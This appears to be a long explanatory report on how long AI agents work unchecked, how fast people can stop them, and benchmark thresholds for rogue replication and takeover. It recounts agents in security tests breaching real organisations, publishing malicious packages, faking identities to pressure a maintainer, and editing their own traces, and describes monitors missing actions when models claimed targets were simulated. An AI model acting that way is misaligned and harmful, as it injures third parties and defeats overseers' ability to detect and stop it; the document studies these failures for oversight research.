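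The size of the overstatement depends on how success falls with task length. In the earlier example, an escape needs 160 hours of skilled human work. If messiness cuts the agent's time horizon from 16 hours to four, its chance of success falls from 13% to 5% under METR's formula with the slope of GPT-5's curve. If the agent's failure rate instead falls during the task as Ord describes (k = 0.6), the same cut lowers its chance of success from 6% to about 0.2%.

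However, a fourfold reduction is only two doublings, so if time horizons on messy tasks also double every 3.6 months, agents would make up the difference in a little over seven months. People could reasonably expect messiness to give them some extra time, but they would need better evidence of a slower trend on messy tasks before expecting it to give them years.

The code review results are also less relevant to whether an agent could escape than to whether it could do a developer's job. Code that a maintainer would reject for poor documentation still runs, and an agent copying itself to another machine would not need to follow a project's style guide. It would still have to avoid suspicion, which could take more care than passing a test. But for the purely technical steps, automatic scoring may be a better measure of what an agent can do than a maintainer's approval.

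Agents might also manage a small escape long before they could sustain a large one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Starting one is easier than keeping it going for weeks while people search for it.

Many harmful actions need neither a long time horizon nor a plan to evade anyone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. Those two mattered more than the other 96, and nobody could have predicted them from the length of the task.

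Hourly checks would probably have missed this run. If the agent started at a random moment, a check would fall within its 22 minutes only 37% of the time. If the agent had needed a person's approval before changing an account or sending a message, it would have been interrupted only twice, although the person would still have had to notice that the recipient was wrong.

A long run is also a poor warning sign. According to the same paper, repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so an agent that has been working for hours may just be stuck. A short run can still be harmful, because an agent can delete the wrong database in seconds.

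Agents are best at quick, well-specified digital actions such as deleting files, sending messages and making payments. Poor judgement makes an agent less likely to outwit the people trying to stop it, but more likely to use these abilities wrongly. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own experiment did little damage because Epoch's staff were checking the result. An agent that made the same kind of mistake and had permission to act on its conclusions could do harm while reporting success, leaving people with no apparent reason to shut it down.

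## How long agents in real use work without human help

How long an agent works before a person checks on it affects whether anyone catches its mistakes in time. Benchmarks don't measure this, but AI companies keep records of how their customers and staff use agents. In early 2026, more than half of the runs in Anthropic's coding agent ended within a minute, and about one in 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes. Since then, people at OpenAI have begun running many more agents at once, so each person has more work to monitor.

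### Running times in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sets of records. One came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't reliably link those calls into sessions, so only the Claude Code records show how long agents ran.

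Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests happened because the number of users doubled, changing the mix of sessions, and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

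The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concluded that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". It noted that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, but warned that the two figures are not directly comparable because METR's measures how long tasks take humans.

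The gap is much smaller when turns are measured by how long the work would take a person. If Claude works five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn contains three and a half hours of human work, and at ten times human speed it contains seven. The longest turns may therefore have been close to the model's time horizon, unless Claude spent much of them stuck or waiting. The case for an overhang is much stronger in everyday use, where the median turn contains less than four minutes of human work at five times human speed.

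The length of a turn also doesn't show how long the agent went unchecked. A user might watch the screen throughout a 40-minute turn, or start a one-minute turn and come back hours later. The running times cover only interactive sessions, in which a user and Claude exchange messages. A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also leaves out non-interactive use, though it acknowledges that such use is a substantial share of activity. The longest runs with nobody watching may well be missing from the data.

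The later study covered about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and counted Claude's actions instead of timing its turns. Claude took about ten actions per user instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When users also left most of the planning to Claude, it took about 16 actions per instruction.

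Agents took about 12 actions per instruction from users who seemed expert in the task, and five per instruction from novices. Some of that difference reflects the work users chose, but after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the model family and several other factors, each step up its five-level scale of expertise still came with 9% more actions. How much an agent does on its own therefore depends on its user as well as the model.

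### How people approve and interrupt

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times.

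Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

The change matters for shutdown because an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, which can be too late if nobody can undo the action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible actions such as sending an email to a customer.

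The interruption rate is also weak evidence of how quickly people would react to something dangerous. In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic did not report how long people took to notice a problem, so its data can't show how long they would take to intervene.

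People supervised complex work less closely. They had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of those for the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. The difference is still some of the most direct evidence for the premise that agents able to do longer tasks can do more between checks, although the two groups of tasks may also have had different users.

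Claude often stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses give people more chances to catch mistakes, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. GPT-6 Astra showed no such doubt when it presented its failed runs to Epoch as a finding. An agent trying to avoid shutdown would also have a reason not to ask for clarification, even when it was unsure.

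### More agents for each person

One person can run several agents at once, which increases the amount of unseen work even if no single run gets longer. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Each week, more than 10% of these users managed at least three agents at once. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

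Growth was especially fast inside OpenAI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that until June, its research staff had worked more hours in total than their agents had run. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. More researchers were also running four or more agents at once, counting subagents that other agents had started.

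By October, the figure was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agent running time per person had nearly doubled in about two months, although OpenAI may not have counted people the same way both times. More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents.

The 5.7 workdays amount to about 46 hours of agent work a day for each researcher. A researcher who spent eight hours a day watching the agents could give each hour of their work only about ten and a half minutes. Researchers have other things to do, so the real figure must be much lower unless software does some of the watching.

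But we can't tell from the total how long any one agent went unwatched. It could come from four agents running for eleven and a half hours each, or from 276 runs of ten minutes. The two cases need very different precautions, because a person could review many of the short runs before the next one started but might see nothing of a long run until it ended.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish without help

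OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled "The jagged frontier" and published on 18 November 2026, estimated how often agents completed the tasks researchers gave them without human help. The table gives the results as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
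|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and sorted tasks by how long it estimated a human would take. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This could inflate the agents' measured success rates, because outcomes are often hardest to judge on open-ended work, where agents tend to do worse. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports may not match.

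An intervention also doesn't mean that the agent failed. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. A researcher might step in to rescue a failing run or just to mention a preference.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which alone could have raised the success rate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they switched to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also lower the rate, since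 people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

To compare these results roughly with METR's measurements, we can put OpenAI's success rates into METR's formula, treating each band as a single task length (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% time horizon without intervention then rises from about 50 minutes in March to two hours and 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the growth at 50% is not much slower than on METR's benchmark.

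Other companies' figures also show people closely involved, but they measure different things. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. That could include anything from correcting one line to writing half the code. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

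### Why benchmark projections exceed internal results

Naam used an indirect comparison to find the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmark projections and internal results at OpenAI and Google. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons, then compared these with the companies' internal figures for matching models.

The gap is wider still for the best model available on 1 September. Naam's projection gives it an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal time horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did, and concludes that forecasters should rely on real-world data now that it exists.

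In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections: that the index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The objection to the index has some merit, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon at about an hour and ten minutes. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would take four and a half doublings in seven months, or one about every seven weeks. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% time horizon would have grown to only about four and a half hours. That is still 22 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the choice of index can explain much of the 133-fold gap, but not all.

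Impossible tasks could explain even more. Researchers may ask for something that can't work, or forget to give the agent access to data it needs. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. The next table uses METR's formula, with the slope of GPT-5's curve, to show how much this would shorten the agent's time horizon.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% time horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% time horizon shrinks by a factor of |
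|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 19% | 40 | 1.8 |

Nobody has established what share of the companies' tasks are impossible, but a share of 19% could by itself explain a gap as large as the ones Naam found with matching models. At 20% or more, an agent would have no 80% time horizon. The gap is also large at 50%, where impossible tasks would do little to widen it. In METR's latest results, GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, which is 18 times the two hours and 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's October data.

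The lack of detailed data from Anthropic is a weaker objection. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticised it for this. If Anthropic's agents did far better in internal use, the gap would not apply to the whole industry. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate. Anthropic is unlikely to be that far ahead of OpenAI, because the two companies' best models have similar scores on Epoch's index and did equally well on Epoch's own work.

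Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR has found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight than for its usual software tasks. A 33-fold difference between a benchmark and a company's daily work is therefore not unusual. Internal research also includes many of the costlier tasks on which Kinniment and colleagues found agents somewhat weaker.

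Part of the gap between the two measurements may also come from how closely people watch the agents at OpenAI. In METR's tests, no one interrupts, so an agent can make a mistake, correct it and still pass. At OpenAI, a researcher who sees the same mistake might step in straight away, and the run would then not count as a success without intervention.

Naam is right that benchmark time horizons are a poor guide to how long companies can leave agents alone with ordinary research. But the internal figures are less suitable for setting a limit on what agents could do, because they also depend on which tasks people chose and how quickly those people stepped in.

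### How delegation can change without a new model

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads, argues that delegating tasks is not the same as automating the whole process. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving them the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. In his view, people can then stay in control without supervising every task, as long as the process has enough points where they can oversee it. He thinks they could lose that control if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop without people.

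Such points of contact are only useful if people exercise their own judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the researchers randomly chose one of two defensible options for the agent to favour, without telling the participants. The specialists went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half still rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

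The experiment suggests that a person can take part in every decision and still have little independent influence on the result. An agent's work may then look closely supervised in a company's records even when the supervision is weak. Both options in the experiment were defensible, so it doesn't show that experts would approve something plainly harmful.

People can also cut back on checking agents much faster than developers improve models. Suppose a company that checks an agent every hour decides to let it run unchecked from six in the evening until eight the next morning. The longest gap between checks grows from one hour to 14 without any change to the model. At METR's latest doubling time, a time horizon would take almost 14 months to grow 14-fold.

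## Incidents that show how fast people stop software acting on its own

People usually take much longer to notice that software is doing something they don't want than to stop it. In the cases with usable timings, they stopped it within about an hour of noticing. Noticing took days in one case and months in others. Such incidents are the most direct evidence on how long intervention takes. The argument about shutdown relies on the assumption that this time will not shrink as fast as time horizons grow.

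### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because disused code on one of its servers flooded the stock market with orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July, Knight began installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal intended for the new software activated that old code. The old code originally counted completed trades so that it would stop when an order was filled. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, which now sent orders without limit.

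The SEC dates the unwanted trading to the first 45 minutes after the market opened, which gives the following timeline.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's systems began sending automatic emails that named the disused code. Staff received 97 of them before trading opened. |
| 9:30 | The market opened and the unwanted trading began. Senior staff saw large positions building up. |
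| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. |
| About 10:15 | The orders stopped. |

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After 9:30, staff could see the positions. The main problems then were that they could not see where the positions came from and that Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC's findings do not include what finally stopped the orders.

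An automatic limit could have stopped the unwanted trades almost immediately. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. If those positions built up evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

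Stopping the orders did not undo the trades. Knight's loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, and other investors had already traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, US share prices had plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* traces the crash to a program that an investor was using to sell 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index.

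According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even if panic caused the heavier trading.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the selling began at 2:32 in the afternoon, and the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange operator CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2:51.

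The safeguard limited the damage by interrupting the market in which the program was trading, so nobody had to identify the program or switch it off. FOW gives no time at which anyone at the fund noticed a problem. The program was following its instructions throughout, and it ran for 19 minutes because it was allowed to sell at any price.

Exchanges later reversed part of this harm by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those just before the crash, but less extreme trades stood. Regulators also added more automatic pauses, requiring exchanges to halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news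 moved the market.

Software can act faster than the people in charge of it can respond, even if it can't do long tasks. Knight's software repeated one kind of action, and the selling program followed a fixed rule, so neither had a meaningful time horizon. Both still did enormous damage before people could respond, because they were fast and had permission to trade.

### Anthropic's models in four security tests

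The AI agents in the 2026 incidents acted far more slowly than the trading programs, yet people took much longer to notice them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models entered real organisations' systems. All four happened during tests in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

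| Model | What it did outside the exercise | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered another party's system and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied a company's user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
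| Internal research model | Entered unrelated organisations' systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic stopped any of these seven runs, although each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic discovered them afterwards. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers every case except the one with Claude Opus 4.6, and dates the earliest to April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified the three cases by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July.

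The Claude Opus 4.6 case happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, at least six months later. The earliest of the other cases went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic does not say what time the unwanted actions began.

The misconfiguration let the agents reach the internet, but inattention better explains why the discovery took months. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have found the problem sooner by monitoring the tests as they ran or by reviewing the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Once staff looked for the problem, they found it in a day. The first three cases also required no rare technical skill, since the models used basic methods and exploited no complex flaws.

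A different fault kept the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 running. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and issued a command to end it. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. The model tried to stop seven more times during the run, and meanwhile searched elsewhere and found the other party's system.

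A working way to end the task might have prevented this. The internal research model had lost its original target when an automatic timer switched the machine off. Anthropic replayed part of the run, this time telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

In the actual incident, the research model had no such exit and stopped only after attacking other systems. Its decision to stop may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

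Some of the harm was permanent, because an organisation can't delete someone else's copy of its data, even after changing any stolen passwords. The public software repository PyPI automatically removed Claude Mythos 5's package within about an hour, but the 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

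### Whether hourly checks would have been enough

Anthropic numbers each model's actions, which makes it possible to estimate how much warning a supervisor would have had. Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It settled on its plan by about the 67th and published the malicious package at around the 1,395th, after hundreds of failed attempts to get an account. If the actions were evenly spaced over a run of at least ten hours, it published the package at least seven hours after settling on the plan. A supervisor who checked every hour would have had about seven chances to notice the preparations.

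People monitoring Claude Opus 4.7 would have had much less warning. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on its intended target for about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions. It then found a real company with a similar name, and 45 actions later it had copied every user's email address. If the actions were evenly spaced, those 45 took 13 minutes in a ten-hour run or 44 minutes in a 34-hour one, so they could all have happened between hourly checks.

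These estimates are rough because some actions take longer than others, but they show that checking at the same interval can be adequate for one agent and useless for another, even when both work for many hours. Claude Mythos 5's persistence let it do harm that a less capable agent might not have managed. It also would have given people more time to step in if anyone had been watching.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

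In July, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also acted against people outside the exercise. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards to see what the models could do with the resources a human attacker would have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this deliberate access with the company's own cases.

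AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the intended limits. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it.

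The unwanted behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. AISI does not say what time the behaviour began, so 2 to 3.5 days passed before anyone there noticed it.

Permissions and inattention both contributed to that delay. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and the alert came from its general security system. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledged that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. Growing capability did affect how long people took to react here, because a permission that was reasonable for weaker agents stayed in place for stronger ones.

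People outside AISI seem to have spotted the problem first. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public examined it in a secure environment. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. None of this alerted AISI. Someone who encounters a misbehaving agent online may not know who is running it, and so may have no way to get it switched off.

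AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases people's vigilance had only narrowly prevented it. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind, including accounts and instructions that other agents in the test had found and used. The activity might therefore have continued if only the run that set off the alert had been stopped.

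### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review began during an OpenAI security test. According to Anthropic, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Capability mattered more here than in Anthropic's own cases because the models had to overcome a barrier rather than use a connection someone had left open.

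OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Neither Anthropic's summary nor The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, which compares the summer's incidents, reports when the models broke out, who noticed, how long the models had access or whether anyone could undo the harm. Without those details, we can't tell whether the models' skill or people's inattention did more to prolong the incident. The incident does show that configuring an agent's environment correctly doesn't guarantee that the agent is contained.

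Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, with easy technical steps, to test whether its models would attempt it. None of the production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. Training can therefore affect whether an agent with the skill to cause such an emergency does so.

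### Noticing a problem and stopping it

The table splits each delay into the time people took to notice the problem and the time they then took to stop it. It leaves out the OpenAI case because these times are missing.

| Case | From the first unwanted action to noticing | From noticing to stopping | What mainly set the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Almost none, though warning emails had gone unread for 89 minutes | About 45 minutes | No automatic limit and no plan for disconnecting |
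| Flash Crash | Not reported | Not reported, but an automatic pause came after 13 minutes | Permission to sell at any price |
| Anthropic, January case | At least six months | The run had already ended | Inattention |
| Anthropic, earliest of the other cases | At least 12 weeks | The run had already ended | Inattention |
| AISI | Two to three and a half days | Within an hour | Open internet access and no live monitoring |

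Faster reactions would have helped Knight most, because its staff knew almost immediately that something was wrong. If staff at AISI had reacted in half an hour instead of an hour, the time from the first unwanted action to the shutdown would have fallen by less than 1%. An alert within an hour of that action would have reduced that time by more than 95%.

People were no faster at stopping AISI's agents in 2026 than at stopping Knight's router in 2012. Two cases are far too few to establish a trend, and the systems were very different, but they fit the assumption that people do not react faster as software improves. That assumption is much weaker where a machine can stop the system. CME's safeguard paused trading without needing anyone's approval, and PyPI removed the malicious package months before Anthropic knew it existed.

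Anthropic tested whether its own automatic monitors would have caught the first three of its incidents. Its newest monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably, but Anthropic built these after the incidents with this kind of behaviour in mind. Claude Code's "auto mode" has a monitor that reviews an agent's proposed actions when no person is approving them. It would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's actions may have looked too much like a normal security exercise.

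An agent's explanations can also mislead a monitor. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the real internet was a simulation. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterward flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) is a follow-up that examines the model's part in what happened. For the accompanying technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test and found that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were not real people. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, and they found similar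 results in models from other companies.

A supervisor who notices the problem may not be able to stop the agent just by sending it a message. Anthropic replayed parts of Claude Mythos 5's run and inserted a reminder not to touch any system outside the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Ending the process, as AISI did, does not depend on the agent continuing to follow an instruction.

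### How incidents come to light

An organisation may take days or weeks to notice that an AI agent has attacked it. In the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, attackers had been inside the network for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. Most of those cases involved human attackers, and AI may since have changed the speed of both attack and defence.

In eleven days, an agent working without a break at five times human speed could attempt 1,320 hours of human work, or 33 forty-hour weeks.

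California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so neither deadline limits how long an incident can go unnoticed.

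The legal definition is also narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Anthropic's four incidents probably fall outside it, because the company reported no injuries and found no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic nevertheless published its first three cases six days after identifying them, and AISI published its case a week after the alert.

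Reports like these come too late to stop the agent they describe, but they can help other organisations find problems of their own. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had disclosed two weeks later, Anthropic's tests might have run for two more weeks with the connection open.

The timing of that review also shows how much the public record depends on who searches for incidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and missed the January case because it was in a set of transcripts the search did not include. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious. The Record reports that AISI has begun scanning about 40,000 past test samples. Other organisations may never have searched, or may have found incidents and kept them private.

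These cases cannot show how often agents get out of control. In its first search, Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. The two organisations counted different kinds of behaviour in different tests, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Both had also turned off safeguards and told the models to attack something, which few ordinary users do.

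The cases also don't show how long people typically take to intervene. An engineer who stops an agent after 30 seconds has little reason to publish a report, so incidents that people catch early are mostly missing, which biases the published delays upward. Incidents that nobody has noticed are missing too, and their delays are still growing.

The explanations in early reports can also change. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed.

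Even the timeline can be unreliable if an agent can alter the evidence. The law firm Lowenstein points out that investigators normally treat logs and edit histories as traces of the conduct they are examining, but AISI's agent had changed some of its own public traces. To establish when such an agent began to misbehave, investigators would need records it could not edit.

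## From horizons to dates: risk thresholds and forecasts

In 2025, METR used time horizons to argue that OpenAI's newest models could not yet cause a catastrophe. It reasoned that agents that still failed at tasks taking an expert a day or two would also fail at the much harder task of escaping human control. The best agents are now too capable for that argument to apply, and forecasters use fast AI progress to predict when far more dangerous systems will arrive. But nobody has established how long a time horizon would make an agent impossible to stop in time.

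### METR's case that the risk was low

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the evaluation as a big step forward in judging whether a new model, or the next few, might pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. Besides measuring the model's time horizon, METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and had OpenAI answer a checklist about anything that might make the results misleading.

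METR concluded that further "incremental" development was very unlikely to make such models dangerous. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than that from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, which lengthened the time horizon on TH1 by about half. METR later called this definition circular, because it covers only development that yields limited improvement. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, it instead assessed the next six months of development.

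The November evaluation named two thresholds:

- **AI research automation:** AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion.
- **Rogue replication:** AI systems can acquire and maintain the resources they need to run independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut those resources down.

METR sees both as precursors to an AI takeover, and both could happen inside a company before it releases a model. A model capable of rogue replication would nearly end the ability to shut AI systems down. METR thought the overall risk of takeover was probably low if models could do neither, although it acknowledged other routes, such as sabotage inside AI companies.

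It then estimated how capable OpenAI's agents might become by April 2026. It resampled its data many times to get a range of growth rates and starting points, and moved each starting point back 60 days in case OpenAI had used an equally capable model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR thought most other ways of calculating this would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound.

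METR had separate reasons for thinking this was too little for either threshold. A tenfold speed-up leaves a researcher a tenth of the original time, and carefully reviewing and correcting an AI's code takes longer than that in some areas. Agents would therefore have to do nearly all the engineering with little oversight, yet METR expected them to keep failing more than 20% of day-long tasks. For rogue replication, agents would have to be even more reliable, because they would need to avoid detection by police and fraud investigators.

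METR also expected agents to do worse in real settings than on its benchmark. Earlier agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it failed all ten attempts at two software projects that METR thought would take a person more than 20 hours.

METR disclosed weaknesses in the argument. It relied on OpenAI's statements about how it trained the model, which METR did not verify, and it assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. METR's tasks might also have been too easy to show that an agent had reached 20 hours. A hypothetical agent that METR constructed by combining the best result any agent had achieved on each task had a time horizon of only about ten hours.

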